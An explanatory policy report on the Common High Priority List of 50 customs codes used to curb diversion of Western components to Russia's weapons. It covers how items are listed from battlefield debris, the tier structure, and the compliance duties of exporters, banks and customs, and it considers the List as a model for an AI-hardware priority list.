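# The Common High Priority List as a model for a priority list of AI hardware

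## What is the Common High Priority List?

The Common High Priority List (the List) is a set of 50 customs codes that the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan drew up in response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The codes cover the kinds of parts found in Russian missiles, drones and other weapons, and machines that make and test such parts. All four jurisdictions already restricted exports of these and many other goods to Russia. The List is a short selection of those goods for people who cannot check everything, such as an exporter with an unfamiliar customer or a customs officer with many shipments to inspect.

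Most of the codes look harmless. Code 8482.10 is ball bearings, and 8532.24 is a type of ceramic capacitor. The American version of the list is the *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Even the nine codes at the top of that list cover goods with wide commercial uses. The product alone therefore tells a seller little about whether a sale is suspicious, so the seller has to look at the buyer and the route as well.

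### Export controls and diversion

An export control is a legal restriction on sending particular goods, software or know-how out of a country. Some controls ban the export outright, while others require the exporter to apply for a licence, which the government can refuse.

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a publication of the KSE Institute in Kyiv, lists twelve members of the coalition behind the controls on Russia: the four that drew up the List, plus Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan. According to the paper, the controls that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 were aimed above all at the long-term development of Russian oil and gas, while those of 2022 were meant, more immediately, to make it harder for Russia to fight the war and to rebuild its forces afterwards. The Foreign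 Direct Product Rule extends the American controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

Diversion is the delivery of goods to a user, place or purpose other than the one declared or permitted. *Circumvention to Russia is a crime* (2024), a poster for exporters from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), shows the simplest case, in which a distributor in a third country buys a product from Japan and resells it to Russia. The paperwork for the first sale may look entirely lawful. Diversion also requires little spycraft. Risinger and colleagues note that an army needs components in bulk, so the trade runs mostly through suppliers and distributors who are willing to take the risk, in countries that do not observe the controls.

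Much of it goes through transshipment hubs, which are countries or ports that goods pass through on their way elsewhere, often with a change of owner or papers. Risinger and colleagues single out Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye. The coalition exports so many goods under the List's codes to these three places that the researchers consider it unrealistic to separate the legitimate trade from the part that continues to Russia. Customs officers and banks face a similar problem with each shipment, and they have much less time to consider it.

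### Customs codes and control classifications

Governments use two largely unrelated systems to number traded goods, and much of what follows depends on the distinction between them.

An HS code is a number from the Harmonized System, the worldwide classification of traded goods. The code becomes more specific from left to right, so 85 stands for electrical machinery, 8542 for electronic integrated circuits, and 8542.31 for processors and controllers. The first six digits are the same in every country that uses the system, and countries add further digits for tariffs and statistics. Every customs declaration includes an HS code, whether the goods are sensitive or not.

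A control classification is the technical category that decides whether a product needs an export licence, based on what the product can do. In the American system, category 3A090 covers chips above certain levels of computing performance, and 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. A processor for a washing machine and a processor for an AI data centre can both fall under tariff code 8542.31, while only the second meets the definition in 3A090. An exporter therefore has to classify the same product twice, under different rules and for different officials. Shearron (2024), writing from a customs broker's point of view in *Controls Against Russia and Belarus Strengthened*, says there is usually no connection between the American tariff code and the export control rules.

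The List is an exception because it uses customs codes to mark goods, while other rules decide whether those goods are controlled. The codes correspond only loosely to control classifications. BIS matches the 50 codes to 27 classifications, and also to goods it labels EAR99, which are lower-technology items without a classification of their own. A customs officer who sees 8542.31 on a form knows that the box should be checked, but cannot tell from the code whether the chips in it are advanced or worth a few cents each.

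This matters less in the Russian case. According to METI's *Common High Priority Items List* (2024), Japan bans the export of all 50 items to Russia, so once the officer knows that a shipment is going there, the code is almost enough to determine whether it is banned. Controls on advanced AI chips depend on performance, so the code can't determine whether a chip is controlled.

### From the first alerts to 50 codes

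The List grew out of American warnings to banks and exporters. On 28 June 2022, four months after the invasion, BIS and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, issued a joint alert about Russian and Belarusian attempts to evade export controls. In August, BIS published answers to common questions about the goods and red flags in that alert. Red flags are features of a customer or transaction that should make a seller ask questions before shipping. In March 2023, the Commerce, Treasury and Justice departments added a note on the use of third-party intermediaries.

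FinCEN and BIS moved from general warnings to a ranked set of codes on 19 May 2023, when they asked for particular vigilance over nine HS codes. Four of them are the codes for integrated circuits. The other five cover data-transmission equipment, radio navigation aids, two kinds of capacitor and a catch-all class of electrical parts. These nine codes still make up the top two of the List's four priority tiers.

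BIS published a longer list of 38 codes in July 2023, which American documents give as the List's start date. The change log of the UK government's *Russia Sanctions* (2023) gives an earlier date of first publication, 30 May 2023, and records two later additions, of seven codes and of five. Subtracting these 12 codes from 50 leaves 38, so the first British version must have been the same length. The European Commission's *Addressing the circumvention of EU export restrictions against Russia* also contains a 38-code EU version, called the "List of High Priority Battlefield Items".

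In September 2023 officials of the four authors met in Washington, and BIS announced the outcome on the 19th in a press release, BIS's *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination in Response to Russia’s Illegal Invasion* (2023). They added seven codes, which made 45, and split the third tier into mechanical and non-mechanical goods. A comparison of the versions before and after shows what the seven were:

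- four codes for bearings;
- two for antennas and other parts of radio, radar and camera equipment;
- one for instruments that analyse materials with ultraviolet, visible or infrared light.

The last addition, in February 2024, brought the total to 50 codes. The five new codes cover computer-controlled machining centres, lathes and milling machines, which cut metal to high precision, and parts for these machines. The UK government's *Update to the Common High Priority List* justified adding them because such machines are crucial to making and maintaining military equipment. The addition took the List further from the weapons themselves, since these machines are used to make weapons rather than built into them.

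No later version seems to exist. The European Commission's *List of common high priority items* (2024) is dated 22 February 2024, and BIS dates its version to the following day. The British page has changed since then only to add translations, first into Russian and Turkish and then, in August 2024, into Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek and Mandarin. The choice of languages suggests where the British government thought the goods were passing through. Risinger and colleagues still worked with 50 types of goods in April 2026. This is a little surprising, because the UK government calls the List "living", the European Commission promised periodic adjustment, and BIS also foresaw updates as new information came in. The public documents do not show whether the pattern of Russian demand has hardly changed since early 2024 or the List's four authors have stopped revising it.

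### Who the four authors are

BIS publishes the List for the United States, the European Commission for the EU, the British government for the UK and METI for Japan. The codes are the same in each copy, but publishing separate copies can introduce errors. For example, the UK government once had to correct a wrong number for code 8529.90.

Japan published last, but it claims a share in the investigation behind the List. Its first notice, METI's *ロシア向け輸出禁止措置と「Common High Priority Items」等の輸出における注意について* (2023), on the export ban on Russia and precautions for exporting these items, is dated 20 October 2023 and contains 45 codes. In it METI states that major countries, including Japan, worked together to investigate and identify the parts in Russian weapons found in Ukraine, and that the List is the result. METI does not detail what Japanese officials examined, so the size of Japan's share is unknown,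 but other documents support its general claim to have taken part. BIS named Japan as a partner in the July 2023 list, and the European Commission did the same for its own 38 codes.

*Sanctions Enforcement Around the World*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, states that all four authors updated their lists during September 2023, which conflicts with the later date METI gives for Japan. METI's own date is the better evidence. Japan most likely took part in the September decision and published its update a few weeks later.

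Four governments or blocs wrote the common list without the coalition's other eight members, which also impose controls on Russia. This took about a year and a quarter from the first American alert, or much less counting from the nine codes.

### Legal status

The List is guidance and does not itself ban anything. The law firm BakerHostetler told its clients in *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2023) that the List "does not impose any additional controls". The binding rules are in the Export Administration Regulations in the United States, Regulation 833/2014 in the EU, the Russia Regulations in the UK, and the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act in Japan. Japan and the EU describe the goods as prohibited, whereas BakerHostetler describes the American rule as a licence requirement for exports to Russia and Belarus.

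Deleting a code from the List would therefore leave the goods under it just as illegal to sell to Russia. A product's absence from the List also doesn't mean that it is legal to sell, and an exporter who checked only the 50 codes would miss a large part of the law. The UK government warns on its page that the List does not cover all of its trade sanctions, and a footnote to the European version contains the same warning.

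The List also doesn't stop anyone from selling these goods to the rest of the world, where nearly all of them go. It is meant to make exporters more careful with such sales. METI (2024) explains in guidance for industry that the goods' importance to the war raises the risk of illegal diversion. When METI reissued its notice in February 2024 with the five machine-tool codes, it again asked exporters to confirm the final destination, use and user of prohibited goods even when the shipment is not going to Russia, and reminded them that exporting to Russia through a third country breaks the ban.

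Guidance can still matter in practice. Baker McKenzie advised companies to expect authorities to treat the items as an enforcement priority, and separate rules attach some obligations to the same codes. Those obligations are covered in the discussion of how companies, banks and customs use the List.

### The AI hardware

Three kinds of equipment matter most for a comparison with AI. An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator and feeds it data quickly, so that the chip spends less time waiting. AI networking gear consists of the switches, adapters and cables that connect accelerators, sometimes many thousands, so that they can work on one model together. Some of this equipment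 is already smuggled; Risinger and colleagues mention "dummy" data-centre servers used to disguise American GPUs on their way to China.

Some AI hardware already falls under the List. BIS includes 3A090, the category for advanced chips, among the classifications that the List's 50 codes cover. This is probably because the codes are broad, not because Russian missiles need data-centre chips. The codes for memory chips (8542.32) and network switches (8517.62) are on the List too, but they also cover home routers and the memory in cheap phones.

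The List raises the question of whether an international AI agreement, which is still hypothetical, could use a similar list for AI hardware. All parties would share this short list of the equipment whose movements deserve the closest checks. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for one, and the analogy has a gap, since the List began with parts recovered from wrecked weapons and AI development leaves no such wreckage.

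## How does an item get on the list?

According to the European Commission, an item is included either because it has been found in Russian military systems on the battlefield in Ukraine or because it is critical to developing, producing or using those systems. Most of the 50 codes are on the List for the first reason, and their route onto it starts with wreckage. The notices that accompany the List do not cite the finds behind any particular code, so outsiders have to reconstruct that route from published work by people who take Russian weapons apart.

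### From wreckage to a customs code

Much of that work comes from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones and has worked with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) presents CAR's field data, including the case of a small converter from a Shahed 136, an Iranian one-way attack drone. The converter sat in the air-data unit, which measures speed and altitude, and changed one direct-current voltage into another that the drone's electronics needed.

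Ukrainians do most of the recovery, and investigators from Conflict Armament Research (CAR) get to inspect only part of what the Ukrainians collect. CAR's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022) describes an inspection that took place only two days after the missiles hit the city. The Shahed was recovered on 22 April 2023.

Next, someone has to open the weapon's electronic modules to reach the circuit boards. Ukrainian military engineers have done this with several intercepted Kalibr cruise missiles. According to EurAsian Times (2026), they examined each component, identified the manufacturers and drew a complete diagram of the missile's structure and functions. CAR's investigators photograph the components and enter their markings in a database. The markings on the Shahed's converter showed that a company based in China made the part between 9 and 15 January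 2023, about 14 weeks before the drone's recovery.

A brand name does not reliably show who made a part or where. Many chip companies only design their chips and leave the manufacturing to a factory in another country, and some of the parts are counterfeit, as the supposed makers have confirmed to CAR. The investigators therefore ask the companies to help trace the parts, and sent more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025. Hayes does not report an answer about the converter, but he describes a trace of two components from the navigation systems of North Korean ballistic missiles, which Russia also fires at Ukraine. The maker, a company in the EU, had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, whose reported customers were three wholesalers in China. One of the three had taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009.

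Tracing of this kind helps find the people who divert goods. Listing an item requires much less information, because an HS code depends on what the item is, not on who made or sold it. A counterfeit capacitor has the same code as a genuine one, and a Chinese converter has the same code as a German one, although the UK government calls the List a collection of "Western items".

Hayes gives no code for the converter, but it fits the description of 8504.40, static converters, which is in the third of the List's four tiers. That code also covers laptop power supplies and phone chargers. An integrated circuit that did the same job in the drone would normally fall under 8542.39, which is in the first tier, so a part's priority can depend on how it is built as well as what it does.

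The list's four authors could not easily have used codes longer than six digits, because their customs codes agree only in the first six. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) drew up an alternative list of 485 ten-digit codes. They could use ten digits because they were studying only Russia's import records. They dropped some goods from the official list, which then had 45 codes, because these goods had mainly civilian uses, and added others that they thought critical to Russia's military industry.

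A short list makes sense because the same parts keep turning up in different weapons. Finding one converter in one drone would hardly justify flagging every phone charger. Conflict Armament Research's *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022) reports that the satellite navigation systems of several cruise missiles contained the same foreign components, and that the Kh-101 missile and the Ka-52 helicopter had identical boards in their on-board computers. By then Conflict Armament Research had identified more than 650 component models from 144 non-Russian makers. For *Silicon Lifeline*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Byrne, Somerville and Byrne inspected equipment that Ukraine had captured or that Russia had fired at it. They found at least 450 types of foreign electronic component in 27 systems, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine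 contain western electronics* (2022).

The four governments have not disclosed how much of this they used. There is some circumstantial evidence that they used CAR's work. The European Commission names the Kh-101 and the Ka-52 among its examples of weapons that contain listed items, and the EU helped pay for CAR's work on dating the Kyiv missiles. The List included the code for static converters from the start, about five weeks after the Shahed was recovered, but that drone is unlikely to be the only reason.

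### The tiers and their tests

The Common High Priority List ranks its 50 codes in four tiers and subdivides the last two. The table combines the European Commission's counts with the reasons BIS gives.

| Tier | Codes | Main goods | Reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Critical role in precision-guided weapons, no Russian production, few makers worldwide |
| 2 | 5 | Wireless and navigation electronics, capacitors | Russia may make some, but prefers to buy from the United States and its partners |
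| 3.A | 16 | Transistors, diodes, connectors, cameras | Used in Russian weapons, with a broader range of suppliers |
| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, optical devices, aircraft parts | Used in Russian weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Needed for production |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Needed for production |

Tier 1 parts meet three conditions. They are critical, so losing them hurts Russia. Russia cannot make them, so it has to import them. Only a few companies in the world make them, so governments have a manageable number of companies to watch.

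The conditions are looser in the lower tiers. Tier 2 covers items that Russia may produce to some extent but prefers to buy abroad. Tier 3.A does not require limited supply, since BIS says its components have more suppliers. The bearings and optical devices in Tier 3.B are listed only because Russian weapons contain them. An embargo on ball bearings is much harder to enforce than one on advanced processors, and the ranking seems to reflect this.

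An investigator examining a circuit board can establish only that Russia uses a part, and perhaps how important it is. Judging the other two conditions requires knowledge of Russian industry and the world market, although the debris sometimes helps. In one Kh-69 cruise missile from August 2024, CAR's team found 39 power transistors of a common type, 30 of them made by Russian companies. This is consistent with transistors being in Tier 3.A. Of the missile's 71 voltage converters, 20 were Russian and two were Belarusian.

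The reasons given for Tier 1 also fit its codes rather loosely. Few companies can make an advanced processor, but 8542.39 covers "other" integrated circuits, which many companies make. BIS does not say how few manufacturers an item must have to qualify for Tier 1, or how much Russian production would move a code down a tier.

Tier 4 has a different test, and it's the reason the European Commission needs its second ground. Investigators can find complicated metal parts in a missile that must have been cut on a very precise machine, though they won't find the machine itself. The European Commission refers to such parts when it explains why the machine tools are on the List. The guidance that Hayes reproduces adds that Russia's arms industry relies heavily on technology from the G7 countries and their partners to make advanced weapons.

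The case for listing chip-making equipment (Tier 4.A) needs one more step, because the foreign chips in a wrecked drone are no evidence that Russia makes chips with foreign machines. Presumably the worry is that Russia would use such machines to replace the chips it can no longer buy. If so, Tier 4.A becomes more important as Russia succeeds in replacing foreign chips with its own, even though fewer foreign parts would then turn up in the debris.

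The tiers don't perfectly separate parts from production equipment either. Tier 4.A includes printed circuits, which weapons contain, and when CAR sorted the components of three weapon systems by tier, some fell under Tier 4.A.

### What debris can and cannot show

Debris is valuable evidence because it proves military use. Once a capacitor has been recovered from a cruise missile, its maker can no longer argue that it is a harmless consumer part. Hayes notes that many of these components were not a focus of strategic export controls before the war. Debris has also helped test official claims. In May 2022 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts. Policymakers and journalists repeated the claim widely, but Hayes reports that nobody has found direct evidence for it. CAR's investigators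 did find many ordinary commercial components, which an arms maker could buy without dismantling appliances.

Debris is much less informative about quantity. A wreck shows how many converters one drone contains, but not how many Russia has bought, how many are in storage, or how many went into civilian products. Even simple shares depend on which parts are counted. Bilousova and colleagues report that Ukraine's public database contained 2,797 parts by early 2024 and that US companies accounted for 72% of them. In CAR's records, only a third of the components from Russian missiles and drones bear the marks of US-owned companies. Both figures can be right, because the Ukrainian database covers foreign parts, whereas CAR also counts Russian parts and parts whose maker it could not identify.

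The date of purchase is often uncertain as well. Russia must have acquired a part between the date in its production mark and the date of the attack. For the Shahed's converter those dates are about 14 weeks apart, so the sale must have been in early 2023. The Kh-69 also contained parts from 2021, and its own markings suggest it was assembled between April and June 2024, so Russia could have bought those parts before the invasion or two years after it. Damien Spleeters of CAR told a US Senate hearing that components from before 2022 implied stockpiling, according to Capital News Service's *US components still found in Russian weapons against Ukraine, experts tell Congress* (2024). That is plausible, but an old part could also have spent a year on a distributor's shelf in Shenzhen before Russia bought it. The purchase date matters because it shows whether the export ban came too late or failed.

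The markings don't show the route, so investigators depend on the sales records of the maker and its distributors. But makers told CAR that they mass-produce such parts without serial numbers and don't know where the parts go after the first sale. Investigators traced the North Korean components to companies in China, but how the parts got from there to a missile factory is unknown.

The sample also favors weapons that come down more or less in one piece, because a missile that explodes on its target leaves far less to examine. By April 2025 CAR had documented 18 Kh-101 missiles but only two Tsirkons, which are hypersonic. Russia does not fire the two types in equal numbers, so these figures do not show how much of the gap is due to the condition of the wrecks. Hayes warns that CAR's data do not give the complete make-up of any missile, let alone of all the weapons in the war. Investigators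 also get no debris from equipment that never leaves Russia. The captured systems in *Silicon Lifeline* partly offset these limits, since they included communications and electronic warfare equipment as well as missiles.

Worn or missing markings are another source of bias. CAR examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones and could identify the brand of a little over 1,400. All but 15 of those were foreign. The rest may well be similar, but some could lack a legible brand because somebody wanted to keep them anonymous.

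CAR compared the List's tiers with the components of the Kh-69, the Shahed drones and the North Korean missiles, and found that less than 10% fell outside the 50 codes. This is good evidence that the List does not miss an important class of electronics, but weak evidence that governments chose its codes well. They built the List from similar debris, so a high match is expected. The codes are also extremely broad. They include all integrated circuits, several classes of transistor and a catch-all code for electrical parts, so it would be hard to build a guided weapon whose electronics mostly fell outside them. Hayes, an export control consultant, calls the List a wide net and its selection of goods poorly targeted, in the same publication that contains CAR's figure.

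### The promise of revision

The European Commission promised to adjust the list periodically, based on what investigators find in Russian systems and how Russia uses sanctioned goods. The list was adjusted as promised for the first nine months, but its codes have not changed since February 2024, and none has ever been removed. A priority list that only grows will become less useful over time, although at 50 codes the effect is still small.

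The EU has continued to change its binding bans. In 2026 it added goods that Russia has used in the war or that contribute to Russian military production, including laboratory glassware, high-performance lubricants and energetic materials (Council of the EU, 2026). A further draft covers nickel powders for coatings in jet engines and beryllium powders for propellants (Council of the EU, 2026). So at least one of the four parties that wrote the List still receives new information about Russian needs, and responds with new law without new codes being added to the List.

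Leaving the codes unchanged is defensible. If they already cover more than 90% of the components that investigators find, a newly found component will seldom need a new code. Glassware and metal powders might qualify under the production test, but the list would no longer be short if it included every useful material.

The order of the tiers is less settled, because it depends on what Russia can make for itself, and that changes. In the Kh-69, 29% of the components with a 2021 production mark were Russian, compared with 90% of those from 2023 and 94% of those from 2024. If this were typical, some codes would belong in a lower tier and the production equipment in a higher one. But this was a single missile. Defence Matters' *Russia Modifies Kalibr Missiles with Cluster Warheads and Imported Electronics, Ukraine Says* reports Ukraine's defence ministry's finding that Russia had tried to switch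 the Kalibr to domestic electronics in 2023 and 2024, but that one made in 2025 again had imported parts in its on-board computer. Ukrainian specialists suspect that the Russian parts had made the missile less accurate. Anyone who had reordered the tiers in 2024 because of the Kh-69 might have had to reconsider a year later.

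## What do companies, banks and customs do with the list?

The 50 codes have stayed the same, but governments have kept attaching advice and legal duties to them. The seller, the bank and the customs officer each see a different part of the same sale, so each can respond differently. Suppose a trading firm that opened in Dubai eight months ago wants to buy 5,000 processors from a distributor in the Netherlands. The chips bear an American brand, the firm will pay in dollars, and the customs code is 8542.31, which is in the List's top tier. Nothing about the order is illegal so far. The distributor may sell to Dubai, and chips under this code are used in lifts and cash registers as well as missiles.

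### The seller

In late September 2023 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint advice for exporters under the name Export Enforcement Five. For the Export Enforcement Five's *Exporting Commercial Goods*, officials had gone through export data for the nine codes in the top two tiers. They looked at importers outside the coalition behind the controls, which they call the Global Export Control Coalition. Three kinds of importer worried them:

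- companies that had received no exports at all before the invasion of 24 February 2022;
- companies that had received exports before that date, but none under the nine codes;
- companies that had already bought goods under the nine codes and then bought far more.

The Dubai firm belongs to the first group simply because it did not exist in 2022. It also almost exactly matches one of the nine red flags in the same advice, a new customer that is based outside the coalition, trades in top-tier goods and was founded after the invasion. An honest chip dealer that opened in Dubai last year would match it too. The cut-off date also becomes less useful over time. In September 2023 it covered companies up to 19 months old, but by October 2026 it covers companies up to four and a half years old.

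The five governments warn that no single red flag proves anything, so the distributor has to look for others. The firm might give a private flat as its business address, have no website, or offer well above the market price. The named recipient might be a freight company or a mail centre, which has no use for processors. With an established customer, the governments advise watching for sudden jumps in the size or value of orders.

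The seller also has to know which countries belong to the coalition. The five governments' list of members leaves out Singapore, which Risinger and colleagues include. A seller who followed the joint advice would therefore give a buyer in Singapore the same extra scrutiny as one in Dubai.

About a week later, going by the dates in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *New BIS Best Practice for Preventing Diversion to Russia* (2023), BIS recommended that sellers get written assurances, at least when they sell goods under the nine codes to buyers outside the coalition. Most sales of these goods to third countries need no American licence, so the assurances take the place of an official check before the sale. The advice also covers re-exporters, such as a Dutch distributor of American chips.

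BIS attached a sample certificate for the buyer to sign. The buyer gives its address, website, line of business and role in the deal, and a new customer adds a copy of its business licence. The buyer states whether it will use up the goods, build them into something else, stock them or resell them, and identifies the end user. It confirms that re-export to Russia or Belarus would require a licence. It also promises to check later buyers against the US government's combined list of restricted parties. Finally, it promises not to supply the goods for use in Russia or Belarus, to either country's armed forces, intelligence services or police, or for weapons of mass destruction.

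When the buyer is a trading firm, the important question is who it will sell to, and BIS suggests asking for that customer's name and address. The Dubai firm may well decline. BIS says only that an unwillingness to answer "may be a red flag". That caution seems right, because traders have an honest reason to keep their customers secret. A supplier who knows the customer can sell to it directly.

A smuggler can easily sign a false certificate, but the form still gives the seller details to check. BIS mentions telephone numbers from the wrong country and businesses with no obvious use for the goods. A written lie is probably also easier to prosecute than silence, although a Dubai company with few assets may not worry much about prosecution in the United States.

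None of this is compulsory in the United States, but the five governments warn that failure to follow their recommendations can lead to fines and criminal charges. Presumably they mean that a seller who ignored the warnings will struggle to claim ignorance if the goods end up in Russia. On 24 September 2024, the G7 countries issued similar advice, which BakerHostetler describes as their first joint guidance on Russian evasion.

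### What EU law requires of the seller

The Dutch distributor also has legal duties under two articles of Regulation 833/2014. Article 12g requires it to include a contract clause prohibiting re-export to Russia or for use in Russia. This requirement applies to the List's goods, which are in Annex XL of the regulation, and also to other sensitive technology and firearms. Article 12gb requires the distributor to assess the risk of re-export and act on what it finds. The European Commission was answering questions about this duty in December 2024 and explained it more fully in *Enhanced Due Diligence for Operators Manufacturing and/or Trading with CHP Items* (2025), where CHP stands for "common high priority".

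The assessment has to cover all of the company's trade in these goods. The company works out which of its products and transactions are at risk, keeps track of the methods Russian buyers use, and repeats the assessment regularly and whenever the sanctions change. It then needs procedures to reduce the risk. The Commission's examples include end-user certificates, references from trusted partners and staff training. For risky customers, the Commission suggests asking whether the manager is ever available to talk, or whether a representative with a general power of attorney sends every message.

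EU companies must also make sure, as far as they can, that the foreign companies they own or control do the same. Without this rule, the distributor could send the order through a subsidiary in Dubai. Companies that sell only inside the EU or to a set list of partner countries are exempt, because the Commission considers their risk relatively low. A Dutch wholesaler that supplies only a Belgian exporter therefore has no duty under Article 12gb, and the exporter must do the checking.

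European exporters now have this duty for 52 codes, two more than the list's 50. In February 2025 the Council added petrol-driven generating sets (8502.20) and a class of electrical switches (8536.50), because investigators had found them in Iranian and Chinese drones that Russia uses. It put the two codes in a separate Annex XLVIII and gave companies until 26 May 2025 to have their procedures ready.

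National authorities may check at any time whether a company has such procedures. The company faces a more serious threat if its goods turn up in Russia, because the authorities may then treat poor due diligence as a breach of sanctions law. But this depends on tracing the goods back to the company, and tracing often ends at the first sale. If one of the 5,000 processors ended up in a drone, investigators might never connect it with the Dutch distributor.

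Unlike everyone else in the chain, the distributor can refuse an order for almost any reason, so it doesn't have to prove that the Dubai firm is a front. The Commission considers the risk under control when a company's checks find no red flags, or when the company has dealt with the ones they found. If the firm won't identify its customer and offers no other reassurance, the sensible course is not to ship.

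### The bank

American export controls cover financing as well as goods. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from financing or otherwise servicing a controlled item if they know that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. The rule applies to banks of any nationality. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, and officials can infer that awareness when a bank has deliberately avoided finding out.

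BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (9 October 2024) says that banks should check a new customer, and where appropriate the customer's own customers, against American lists of restricted parties and lists of companies that have shipped goods under the List's codes to Russia since 2023. Banks should repeat both checks regularly. The 50 codes thus help banks identify suspicious companies, whatever those companies are shipping today. Commercial firms compile the second kind of list from trade data, and the Trade Integrity Project, an initiative of the British Open-Source Centre, offers one free of charge.

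The bank does not have to drop a customer because of a match. BIS recommends that the bank find out whether the customer trades in goods subject to American export controls and, if so, ask it to certify that it has adequate safeguards.

The Dubai firm would probably pass a check of past shipments, because it is new and may not have shipped anything yet. Such checks work poorly against people who can register another company. The firm's address may be more useful. BIS wants banks to notice companies that use an address it has linked to diversion, or that share premises with a party on its Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. BakerHostetler reports that in November 2024 BIS added 40 entities to the list for buying or trying to buy goods for Russia, and also added four addresses.

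When a payment arrives, the bank has little information about the goods, because an ordinary payment message names the payer and the recipient but not the customs code. A bank that finances the sale may also see the invoice or the air waybill, on which the code can appear. BIS accepts that exporters usually know more about the goods, and it generally does not expect banks to look for red flags in real time. For cross-border payments that are probably connected with exports, however, it expects banks to compare the names and addresses with a few lists of especially dangerous parties and hold the payment if there is a match.

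Otherwise the review comes after the payment. BIS singles out four red flags as signs of a high probability of evasion:

- a customer who refuses to give details about end users, intended use or ownership;
- a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted list;
- an address shared with a listed party, or one that BIS has linked to diversion;
- a last-minute switch that moves the payment away from a country of concern.

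If the bank cannot explain the red flag, BIS recommends that it refuse future transactions with the parties. A bank that follows this advice may well let the first Dubai order through and stop the second. This is a much bigger obstacle for someone who needs a steady supply through the same company than for someone who uses a new company each time.

The bank is also expected to send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau. It includes a key term in the report so that investigators can identify the kind of case. For Russia the term is still FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS. In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS introduced another, FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT, for evasion unrelated to the invasion of Ukraine. A report on the Dubai order would use the older term, and a report on AI chips smuggled to China would use the newer one.

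BIS uses the reports in its investigations and sometimes sends information back to the bank. If that information shows that a customer is breaking the rules, the bank can no longer say that it did not know. BIS then expects the bank to stop servicing the illegal exports and, if appropriate, to end the relationship. Information from BIS gives the bank a much stronger reason to refuse than a few odd features in a payment.

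### The customs officer

At the Dutch airport, a customs officer sees a declaration with the code, quantity, value, sender and recipient in Dubai. If the box were going to Russia, the code alone would nearly determine whether the shipment was restricted, under American rules as well as Japan's outright ban. The United States has a list of more than 2,600 industrial goods that need a licence for Russia, and BakerHostetler explains that the six-digit code determines whether a product is covered, even when the product does not fit the description printed beside the code. The codes in the List's third and fourth tiers were on the American list by September 2023, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High-Priority Items* (2023).

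For the shipment to Dubai, the code only gives the officer a reason to pick this box out of thousands. The officer can compare the declared value with the market price, check the recipient against sanctions lists, and open the box to see whether the goods match the papers. The officer can also request the sales contract to see whether it contains the clause against re-export. But stopping the shipment requires a legal ground, such as a false declaration, a sanctioned recipient or evidence that the chips will go on to Russia. The age of the Dubai firm is not a legal ground, but it may justify a delay and a call to the national sanctions authority, which can ask the distributor for its risk assessment.

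Another officer may handle the same processors a few weeks later, when they leave Dubai. If the new papers give Moscow as the destination, this officer can see the diversion more clearly than anyone else in the chain. But European law doesn't bind Emirati customs, so without a local rule the officer may have no power to stop the shipment.

### Persuading other governments

The United States and its partners have asked other governments to stop re-exports to Russia. EU Reporter's *EU adopts 15th sanctions package against Russia* (2024) reports that the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, has visited important third countries, and that the EU regards unusual growth in trade in particular goods as hard evidence of evasion. The common codes are useful in such talks because the envoy can use them to compare European export figures with the other country's own figures for exports to Russia.

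In *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), the Council of the European Union asks these governments to adopt and enforce measures that keep listed goods of EU origin from being resold to Russia. This is a fairly modest request, since it leaves them free to re-export Chinese chips under the same codes. The passages on re-exports don't name any government that has met the request, so it is hard to tell what the EU would accept.

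The clearest reported successes concern banks. In *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, the European Commission says that talks with third countries made some planned measures against financial institutions unnecessary. In April 2026 the EU also lifted its ban on transactions with five institutions, which had taken steps to close loopholes. This suggests that the threat of losing European business can work. But the Commission is judging its own diplomacy, and closing a payment channel does not by itself stop a shipment of chips.

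When persuasion fails, governments usually act against individual companies, which gives sellers and banks specific names to refuse. In the April package the EU placed tighter export restrictions on 60 entities, 28 of them outside Russia, in China (including Hong Kong), Türkiye, the UAE and Thailand. It added 51 more in its next package, which the EU Sanctions Compliance Helpdesk's *21st package of sanctions against Russia* dates to 23 July 2026. *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* places 27 of these outside Russia, including three in Kyrgyzstan. The US additions of November 2024 also included companies in China, India, Malaysia, Singapore and Türkiye.

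### The ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan

On 23 April 2026 the EU went further and restricted exports to a whole country. It used its "anti-circumvention tool", which lets it ban exports of particular sanctioned goods to a third country where the risk of re-export to Russia is especially high. The ban also covers related services. The EU created this power in its 11th package of sanctions and first used it in the 20th. The legal basis is Article 12f of Regulation 833/2014, and Annex XXXIII lists the goods and countries (Caponetti, 2026, *Overview of EU sanctions against Russia and Belarus*).

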